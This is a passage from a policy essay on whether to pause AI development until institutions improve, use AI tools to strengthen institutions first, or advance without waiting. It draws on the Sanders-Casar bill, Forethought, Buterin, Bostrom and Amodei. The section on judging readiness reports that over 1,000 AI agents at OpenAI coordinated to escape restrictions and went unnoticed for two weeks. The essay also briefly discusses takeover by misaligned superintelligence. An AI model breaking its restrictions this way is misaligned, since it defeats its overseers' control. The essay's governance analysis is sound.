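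In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill based on a similar idea, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's disempowerment, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

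Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identifies a serious drafting problem. The bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would prohibit systems that leading companies already have, whatever the new department later decided. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

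Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the original bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### When institutions no longer need people

Even thoroughly repaired institutions could fail again. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and economies and states depend on human labour and thought to function. They write that the second reason is easy to miss because nobody has seen what happens without it.

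States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Economies also depend on people. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems can do most of the work, including policing, governments and companies will have fewer reasons to keep people satisfied.

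Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which are funded largely by outside income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Taxes on AI profits could put any government in that position.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a government automates its administration because rival states are becoming more efficient. Remedies in one area can also weaken another. If a state taxes AI companies and distributes the money, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but its citizens then rely for income on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

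The rentier comparison is suggestive, but oil states differ in many other ways. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a windfall. It is an imperfect test, though, because Norway also went on taxing its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. A visible crisis might lead people to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect stopping it to be difficult, because the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion.

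A parliament that works well today may do so partly because its members need the people they govern, and that need would weaken as AI capabilities grew. If so, repairing institutions before advancing capabilities would not be enough. The repairs would also have to hold up when most human work is unnecessary. Beginning early would help, because people can bargain for stronger rights more easily while employers and governments still need them.

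Kulveit and colleagues want both repairs and new arrangements. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI-generated revenue, and statistics that track the AI share of the economy separately from labour and capital. They also recommend tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates to represent people's interests, which fit the tools-first position. They do not propose a general halt. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't, and they concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

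### Whether anyone can slow a technology down

All the proposals for a pause assume that governments can hold back a technology that many people want. Sandberg surveyed earlier attempts and found that they had mixed results.

| Technology | What governments did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser weapons | Agreed on a ban in 1995, before any army had used them in battle | Interest has stayed low, though weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors partly get round the ban |
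| Military weather modification | Prohibited it by treaty in 1977, after attempts at cloud seeding in the Vietnam War | Nobody has made it militarily useful |
| Chemical weapons | Banned them by treaty, with a fairly effective enforcement organisation | Some states have still acquired or used them, but they are much rarer than they could be |
| Strong encryption | The United States restricted exports in the 1990s | Code crossed borders easily, and the controls largely failed |
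| File sharing | Prosecuted it around the world | It survives, although cheap streaming has reduced the demand |
| Online gambling | The United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments in 2006 | People still get round the law, but no large market aimed at Americans has grown up |

None of the bans in these and other cases was completely effective, but Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, incentives are strong, and many parties are involved.

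Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for a pause on AI than blinding lasers or weather modification. The latter two are weak evidence because it is easy to give up a weapon that few armies want or that barely works. Many governments had reasons to want nuclear weapons, and the basic secrets got out, but controls on raw materials, processes and key components still limited their spread. According to Sandberg, political pressure did more than legal restrictions to keep those controls working.

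Training a frontier AI system, like making nuclear material, takes large facilities that governments can find, in this case data centres full of specialised chips. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would prohibit new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The United States and China could also inspect each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scheme with auditors in data centres and chip factories, so that each government could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in places it could check. If a country had 10 million advanced chips, that would still leave up to 150,000 unaccounted for. Whether those were enough to train a dangerous system would depend on how efficient training had become.

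A finished model is much more like encryption software. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers a system learns in training, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Once a developer publishes the weights, no inspector can recover every copy. A pause therefore has to take effect before developers finish training and release a model. It also becomes harder to enforce over time, because better methods let people reach the same capability with less computing power. If chip production continues during a pause on training, hardware could run ahead of software, which Bostrom calls a computing overhang, and progress could be more abrupt when it resumes.

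AI does not meet Sandberg's other two conditions. Companies, investors and armed forces all want it, and no single authority can stop every developer. A talk at FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that a treaty would have to cover the whole world, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the United States to pursue international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) objects that the pause would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a pause of some years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

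The historical record fits Marcus's view better than the bill. Sandberg found that bans affect research and commercialisation more than they affect the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work openly, obey the law and need funding. Bans on recreational drugs, for example, drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs, but production and use remained widespread. Frontier AI research happens mainly in companies with offices, salaried staff and investors, so governments could probably slow it considerably. That may be enough for a pause, but a permanent ban has to hold against every developer indefinitely, and nothing in Sandberg's survey suggests that a ban on something so widely wanted could do that.

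### When the wait would end

A pause until institutions are ready needs a test of readiness, and the existing proposals use very different ones. The Statement relies on scientific and public opinion, without specifying how much agreement is enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until people had developed and implemented proper mitigation, potentially for decades. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has the clearest end, since anyone could see whether the new department had issued its rules. But a weak or captured department could issue bad rules, which would end the pause just as quickly as good ones.

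Critics can reasonably say that "repaired" has no agreed meaning, so both sides could abuse the position. Opponents of AI could extend the pause forever by finding new faults in government, and a government worried about a rival could declare its institutions ready when nothing had changed.

The best reply is that nobody needs to certify a whole system of government. A medicines regulator can approve a drug once the manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective, even if the health service is imperfect. Hardin reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the Statement in similar terms, saying, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

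Another option is to allow AI development by default and set a condition for stopping it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains that countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes judged that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Nobody would have to define a repaired institution, but the safety institutes must notice the danger in time and governments must act on their judgment.

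Someone therefore still has to check whether the judges are competent, but the check can be fairly concrete. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gained access to the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover it. A government could stage a similar incident to see how soon its regulator found out, whether officials reached a sound decision, whether they could shut the system down, and how quickly they withdrew a mistaken order. If legislators set the pass mark in advance and had an outside body run the test, neither side could easily change the mark later.

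Passing such a test would show that a regulator could handle systems like those in the exercise. But the next generation might behave quite differently, so the regulator would have to pass again before each large increase in capabilities. This would mean a series of shorter pauses instead of one long wait for better government.

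## The case for using AI to improve institutions first

A regulator that has to pass a new test before each increase in AI capabilities needs a way to improve between tests. Hiring and training take years, and the systems staff must understand keep changing. Supporters of the tools-first position think AI could do much of the repair work.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made a detailed case for this in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Forethought published in March 2025. They divide the promising applications into three groups:

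- Epistemic tools help people find out what is true and foresee what may happen. Besides forecasting and fact-checking, they include help with philosophy, where people could make a catastrophic moral error without noticing.
- Coordination tools help groups reach agreements, check them and keep them.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with one danger directly. They might automate research into AI safety, protect powerful models from theft or detect a new virus early enough to contain it.

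The first two groups could make institutions better. A risk-targeted tool mostly reduces how good institutions need to be. For example, if doctors contain a virus in its first week, the health ministry has little left to do.

### Why a few months might matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think companies will eventually build most things that people will pay for, so they do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. Extra effort might gain only weeks or a few months on the most obviously profitable applications, but many months or even years on neglected ones. Even a small gain can decide whether protection arrives before the danger. This is more likely when AI progresses quickly, and a numerical example shows why.

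Suppose a defence against a new kind of cyberattack is expected six months after the attack, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of twelve months. The defence then has a 31% chance of coming first. A project that brings it forward by three months raises that chance to 40%. If AI progress is four times as fast, the expected gap shrinks to six weeks and the standard deviation to three months. The same three-month gain then raises the chance from 31% to 69%.

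The second result assumes that the project still saves three months when everything else takes a quarter of the time. That is plausible if the saving comes from something AI can't speed up, such as settling the legal questions before the technology is ready, but less so if it comes from programming, which faster AI would have sped up anyway. As with quantum-safe encryption, the defence also has to be in use, not just invented.

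### Four ways to speed up a negotiation tool

Two AI companies might each accept slower development if the other did too, but not want to reveal how far they have got. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a tool that might help. Each company has an AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks executives about whatever it is most unsure of. The delegates then work with a neutral mediator system that can receive confidential facts from both sides without passing them on. The mediator looks for a deal that both companies would like, and the executives decide whether to accept it.

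Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list four ways to speed up an application like this.

**Data and evaluation.** Developers of AI negotiation tools need examples to train on and a way to score the results. Suppose two AI companies disagree about how long to test new models and how many outside inspectors to admit. The first company values getting its way on testing at 80 points and on inspectors at 20. The second values them at 30 and 70. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, they get 80 and 70. A benchmark with thousands of such cases could measure how often a tool finds the better deal. It could also let the tool improve through automated practice, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. But real negotiators' preferences don't come with known scores, so a tool could excel at the benchmark and still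 misread people.

**Scaffolding** is the software around a model that organises its work. One copy of the model might draft offers while another compares them with the executives' instructions and looks for leaks. The next generation of models may make scaffolding unnecessary, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worth building if the improvement comes at a critical time or if its use produces data for later versions.

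**Computing power.** A treaty with ten open issues and four options for each has about a million possible versions (4¹⁰). Checking what twenty governments would think of every version would take about 21 million judgements. An efficient search needs far fewer, but those judgements still cost money. As AI automates more research, progress on each application will depend more on how much computing power it gets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want people to persuade company leaders and governments to set aside computing power for important tools.

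Some applications mainly need a better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy before people will adopt them. For high-stakes negotiation, meeting these needs is probably the slowest step. Forethought concedes that the necessary security does not exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably serve a person's real interests rather than please them in the short term. It suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

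Even a perfectly secure mediator would leave people with a reason to lie. If a seller will accept 60 and a buyer will pay 100, a mediator that splits the difference sets the price at 80. If the seller claims to need 90, the price rises to 95. But if the buyer's limit is 85 instead of 100, the same lie prevents a deal that would have helped both. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can remove this temptation completely without giving up many good deals. Designers can at best make lying rarely worthwhile.

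Money and engineers can speed up the first three parts considerably, but they do less for the fourth. If a ministry takes five years to trust a tool, building it six months sooner makes little difference. If so, a funder who cares about institutions should probably start with trials inside them, even while the tools are still mediocre.

### How many people should work on this

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's figure of 30% of people working on existential risk is for the present. They think more than half could reasonably work on related projects once the applications matter a great deal. They argue that the area is under-explored, and that people working in it can direct far more thinking than they could do themselves. It also has room for many separate projects, whereas people in politics often compete for influence over a few important decisions.

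These are judgements rather than calculations, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives some reasons to doubt them. The main ones are that companies would have done the same work anyway and that better models will soon make it obsolete. It recommends choosing applications that the market neglects, and work that will outlast one generation of models, such as good datasets. By that standard, a tool for negotiating supply contracts needs no charitable help, but one for treaty talks or parliamentary committees might. Such opportunities are limited, so the case for moving some people into this work is stronger than the case for moving 30%.

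### Whether the tools speed up AI itself

A tool that improves institutions could still do harm if building it brought dangerous AI closer. Forethought argues that some applications, including automated negotiation, are peripheral to AI progress. They may speed up that progress by adding to the excitement about AI and so attracting investment, but they also slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small.

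Forethought accepts that other tools could have a larger effect. Automating research in one field, for instance, may help automate it in others. It would then compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with what people would have achieved in the time lost. If a tool lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but brings advanced AI forward by two months, it is worth building as long as each month of extra preparation would have lowered the risk by less than 0.25 points. Someone who expects governments to use extra time well will estimate a higher monthly figure and reject more tools. The institutions-first and tools-first camps can therefore disagree about whether to build a tool even when they agree about its effects.

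The argument is strongest for simple tools that use existing models and weakest for automated safety research, which needs many of the same skills as capabilities research. Negotiation may also be less peripheral than Forethought suggests. Training an AI delegate to negotiate well means training it to understand people's motives and change their minds, which a manipulative AI system would also need to do.

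Forethought considers slowing risky AI work part of a sensible portfolio, but less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective applications. One reason is that a single willing funder can start a good project, which reverses the unilateralist's curse. The other is that people who try to hold back a technology have to fight those who want it, whereas almost everyone can support a useful tool.

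### A society that can keep solving its problems

Raymond Douglas (2025) goes further in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, arguing that a society good enough at cooperating, steering its institutions and understanding its situation could remove most of the existential risk that people create, perhaps permanently. Hardly anyone wants the world to end, so he reasons that if people do destroy it, they will have failed in at least one of these ways. AI makes improving these abilities more urgent, but it also makes unprecedented improvements possible. Douglas concludes that such improvements might deserve a higher priority than technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a society that coordinated well could avoid building dangerous systems for as long as necessary.

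One commenter objected that people can never finish improving how they think and cooperate, so no fixed threshold would make them safe. Douglas agreed and described the goal as a tipping point after which people can keep solving new problems as they arise. This goal is more plausible because it only requires society to improve as fast as its problems grow. A commenter also pointed out that people might cause a disaster because they had not understood something important in time. Even a cautious and cooperative society could run a fatal experiment without knowing the danger.

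Douglas lists several difficulties himself:

- The standard for "good enough" may be very high.
- Adoption could be hard where it matters most, especially in international coordination and democratic oversight.
- Some disagreements come from real differences in values. Some people would accept a substantial risk from AI in the hope that faster medical research will save them or their families.
- Governments may need more power to prevent catastrophic misuse of technology, while citizens need more control over governments. Without that control, the result could be a stable dictatorship.
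- Keeping a whole civilisation true to its purposes may be as difficult as aligning AI.

In a discussion of the last point, a commenter argued that the US Federal Reserve broadly pursues maximum employment and stable prices within the law, and that anyone who built an AI system with the same powers and equally good behaviour would seem to have solved alignment. This suggests that some existing institutions are a fairly good place to start. But the commenter noted that institutions are hard to copy, so researchers cannot test them as they test AI models. To learn how a central bank would behave under new rules, a reformer usually has to change the rules at a real bank.

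### Whether there is enough time

Douglas accepts that his strategy fails if AI advances extremely fast. But he thinks people could already get much more out of existing models, and that Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, might be good enough for tools that everyone needs. More advanced systems might be necessary for international agreements or for overseeing AI companies, but only a few people would have to use them.

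Models have improved a lot since then. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. This progress makes it harder to argue that the tools must wait for better models, and it leaves institutions less time to adopt the tools.

The available time also depends on what AI changes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible paths. In the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, and institutions face it in roughly their present condition. In the second, AI transforms the economy first. In the third, AI first becomes part of how people find information and make decisions, so they have better advice when the greatest dangers arrive. Forethought favours the third path and thinks people can make it more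 likely. It finds the case for concentrating on a sudden breakthrough weak, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and less advanced systems should therefore change a great deal first.

That is a reason to expect useful tools before superintelligence, but they will help only if institutions use them. Forethought replies that people can adopt a technology very quickly once it is good enough, which has often been true of consumer products. A ministry will probably move more slowly, because it has procurement rules, confidential data and officials who must answer for mistakes.

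### The comparison with the internet

People once hoped that the internet would make societies wiser. A commenter on Douglas's post wrote that in 1980 the internet would have sounded far more promising for coordination and sensible decisions than a language model like Claude 4, but that it had not been great at this. The commenter expected efforts to steer language models towards good uses to have about as much effect as internet activists had. Another commenter, who first went online in the early 1990s, remembered the internet as surprisingly cooperative and said the trouble began when Facebook started to optimise for engagement and learned that rage increased it.

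The two accounts point to different remedies. If every powerful means of communication strengthens good and bad behaviour alike, building better applications will have a limited effect. If commercial incentives caused most of the harm, people can change who pays for a tool and what its makers try to maximise.

Douglas expects language models to make things both better and worse by default, but he sees some advantages over the internet. The heads of leading AI companies worry about extinction, control over AI is concentrated enough that it may be easier to steer, and much depends on informing a fairly small number of powerful decision-makers. The small number of decision-makers is the most convincing advantage, since a government can pay for a forecasting system with no advertisements and no incentive for keeping users angry. Concentrated control is a more doubtful advantage because it also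 helps anyone who wants to steer AI towards worse ends.

### What the tools would do for an institution

The table places four of the tools from Forethought's design sketches beside the functions of an institution.

| Function | Tool | What it would do | What it would leave to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Forecasts on demand | Answer a question about the future as well as a top human forecaster | Asking the question and acting on the answer |
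| Deciding | Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people, summarise their views and revise a proposal until it has broad support | Settling real conflicts of interest |
| Acting | Confidential monitoring | Check that parties are keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets | Punishing violations |
| Correcting | Structured transparency | Let citizens check an institution's conduct without exposing sensitive information | Making the institution change |

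Britain's Post Office shows why the last function matters. It used evidence from faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. A monitoring system with access to internal records might have detected that reports of faults contradicted the organisation's public assurances. But managers continued the prosecutions despite having those reports, so an alert would have helped only if it reached someone with the power to stop them.

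Some of the tools don't require more advanced AI. One commenter on Douglas's post suggested that the most successful recent example is probably Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that uses fairly simple algorithms to add context to misleading posts. People could keep improving such tools during a pause in frontier AI development.

### Feedback in both directions

Forethought also gives a reason to start early that does not depend on any single tool. It argues in a 2026 essay about AI and human reasoning that good reasoning helps people recognise and build better ways to reason, while bad reasoning makes improvement harder. Its example of the first is the Scientific Revolution. Cults that cut members off from sceptical friends and relatives are an example of the second. AI adds more feedback, because developers train later models on text that earlier ones produced, and because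 people's early experience with AI affects what they later demand from it.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. If each improvement leads to another one *k* times as large, with *k* below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first improvement. That is twice the first improvement when *k* is 0.5 and ten times when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the process continues until something else stops it. The same formula applies when reasoning gets worse.

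Forethought thinks AI will weaken two forces that used to keep this feedback in check. The first is that spreading propaganda and maintaining good sources of information both took a lot of human effort, which AI can now replace. The second is that people adapted to new forms of deception, but they may not adapt fast enough when AI changes quickly. The feedback still has limits, because even people who reason well can't fully predict the future, and people can only be deceived so easily.

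Nobody has measured *k*, and a few historical examples can't show whether it is closer to 0.5 or 0.9. Developers can also filter the text they use for training. Still, the argument exposes a weakness in plans that rely only on a pause. If developers stopped training new models, people would still use existing ones, which could continue to improve or damage public debate while legislators worked on reform.

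### Small groups and binding promises

People can use coordination tools for bad purposes. Forethought warns that confidential versions could help price-fixing companies, criminal gangs or people planning a coup. It wants developers to concentrate on designs that favour defence, but says it is not yet confident which designs do.

In principle, easier coordination could help large groups most, because they have far more pairs of people who need to trust each other. Four conspirators have six such pairs, while a thousand citizens have 499,500. But the conspirators can start using a tool immediately, without a public consultation or a vote. A tool might therefore favour small groups at first, and a coup during that time could prevent large groups from gaining the advantage later. A commenter on Douglas's post described another bad outcome, in which people form a few well-coordinated factions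 that are at peace internally but hostile to each other, and almost all of them are wrong about something crucial.

Tools that make promises binding carry a different risk. People often doubt a threat that would also hurt the person making it. If an AI system would carry out the threat automatically, it becomes credible, and whoever gets such a system first can use it for extortion. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that humanity might lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. Expiry dates and a right of appeal would help people correct mistakes, but they also make promises less reliable. Collingridge would advise accepting less reliable promises while people still understand a technology poorly.

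Buterin built his programme around the fear of concentrated power. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that the pursuit of profit alone will not produce the technologies that make the world safer. He proposed "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains the danger of leaving out each part. If people ignore defence, they risk catastrophe or permanent rule by a self-appointed protector. If they accept central control, the centre may itself become the danger. If they give up acceleration, they lose the benefits of growth while whoever cheats gets ahead. The programme extends well beyond AI, with examples including open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and prediction markets.

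In November 2026 Buterin applied similar reasoning to a plan from the writer Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded AI companies race ahead and use their lead to make the technology safe. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin objected that several companies following this plan could begin to see each other as threats and start an arms race. He prefers publicly available models, distributed defences and oversight across borders. Public access would spread power more widely, but developers cannot withdraw model weights once they have published them.

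Buterin found one criticism of d/acc most compelling, that defences may take too long if superintelligence is only a few years away. He first proposed legal liability, mainly for people who use AI, but perhaps also for owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week, and each authorisation would cover every chip or none. Developers would lose little until someone used the mechanism, but manufacturers would have to install it before the emergency, and governments would have to create or choose three bodies that their rivals also trusted.

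## The case for advancing AI without waiting

Unlike Buterin's emergency switch, a pause that governments actually imposed would have drawbacks from the first day, and some people think these outweigh any benefits of better institutions. Nick Bostrom counts the people who would die during the wait. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about which governments would take the lead. Others expect later AI to repair institutions far better than people can now, or think that little else matters until engineers know how to control AI. A person can accept one of these arguments without accepting the rest, and Amodei now wants AI progress to slow down.

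### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom counts these deaths among the harms of delay, because superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that cause most of them.

He counts only people alive today and leaves out what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now.

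If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch increases average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Here *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, 1,400 is the average number of years people would have left if they survived the launch, and 40 is the average without a launch. The condition holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare average lifespans, and Bostrom does not present them as policy advice.

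People can also launch later, after more safety research. If they launch after *t* years, the average remaining life is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *P*(*t*) is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens at time *t*. The first part counts the years people live while waiting. The second part counts the years lived after the launch by those who are still alive then and survive it.

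If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If safety work removes 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. Faster progress shortens the wait to about four years at 50% a year and about twenty months at 90%, because the work is done sooner.

In this model, better institutions can justify waiting only by making *P*(*t*) fall faster. In the earlier example, which assumed a 10% transition risk and counted only catastrophes, people had to cut the risk by about 0.18 percentage points to justify waiting another year. On Bostrom's assumptions, they would have to cut it by about 2.2 points.

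That figure is probably too high for short waits. A constant death rate of one in forty is 2.5% a year, but the current rate is roughly 0.75% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year). The rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, so the simplification matters less over several decades. For the next few years, the necessary cut is closer to 0.6 points.

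Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have a system they could launch, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have such a system, since researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. If safety test results can guide the decision, he thinks it is better still to launch early when a system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing. He points out that this works only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. His approach therefore needs a competent institution when the pressure to launch is greatest.

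He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, with less public oversight. A temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped make their interests central to the subject. Bostrom doesn't really dispute this. In an online discussion of his paper, he wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that leaves out future generations, but that it might deserve a voice in a "moral parliament" of several ethical theories. The paper also cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if future people count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction.

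Haggstrom has another objection, which applies even if only existing people matter. He doubts that most of them would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's model doesn't account for consent, and averaging lifespans can't replace it. But Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so a healthy majority could vote for a delay that many people in those groups would not survive.

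### Handing the lead to others

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever leads may become hard to catch.

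Amodei expects a country's lead in AI to matter a great deal. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent by watching every citizen and replacing the soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order.

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he thinks they would use it better than autocracies, so he accepts much of the causal claim behind the institutions-first position. He disagrees about the order, because a careful country that stops to repair its institutions may let a careless one finish first, as in the invented example of the two regulators.

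In January, Amodei argued that democracies should widen their lead over China by refusing to sell it advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use some of the extra time to build AI more carefully. If the controls put them two years ahead and they wanted to stay at least six months ahead, they would have eighteen months to use this way. During that time, companies in democracies could compete under common laws. He later proposed that governments require outside testing of the most powerful models and be able to block dangerous ones.

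The same reasoning applies to companies. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

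By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about the pace, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Others then used his earlier argument against him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had just stressed the importance of winning. In December Amodei said the United States should not pause unless China did too. He called the chances of China joining "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), but added that "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support a global freeze if the parties could verify it.

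Amodei's company sells the technology he doesn't want to stop developing unilaterally, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, because factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

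That last point is the most damaging. Which country builds the system first matters a great deal if the main danger is that a government will use a controllable system for conquest or repression, but hardly at all if the main danger is that nobody can control it. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, so he wants neither a race at full speed nor a pause by one side.

The argument from rivals is therefore a strong objection to pausing alone, but a weak one to a pause that rivals join and can check. Competition also limits what a careful leader can do without an agreement. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the present lead is only a few months. That might be enough time to run more safety tests, but not to rebuild a regulator.

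### Leaving the repair to later AI

If AI will soon be far better than people at designing laws and settling disputes, trying to reform institutions now may be wasted effort. Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence could predict the likely consequences of major decisions and help countries avoid war. Amodei hopes that once AI can do most work, people will be able to use it to restructure markets. The tools-first camp would start with the systems people have now.

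Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, presents an argument for preparing only for alignment and leaving all other problems to later AI. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument is right about some problems and wrong about others.

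People can leave part of the search for new drugs until later. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 possible drugs a year, and that in three years AI will let it test 100,000 a year. Paying for a second laboratory now would add 3,000 results by then, which the first laboratory could match in eleven days using AI. The early work could still help patients who can't wait, but it would make almost no difference to what doctors know ten years from now.

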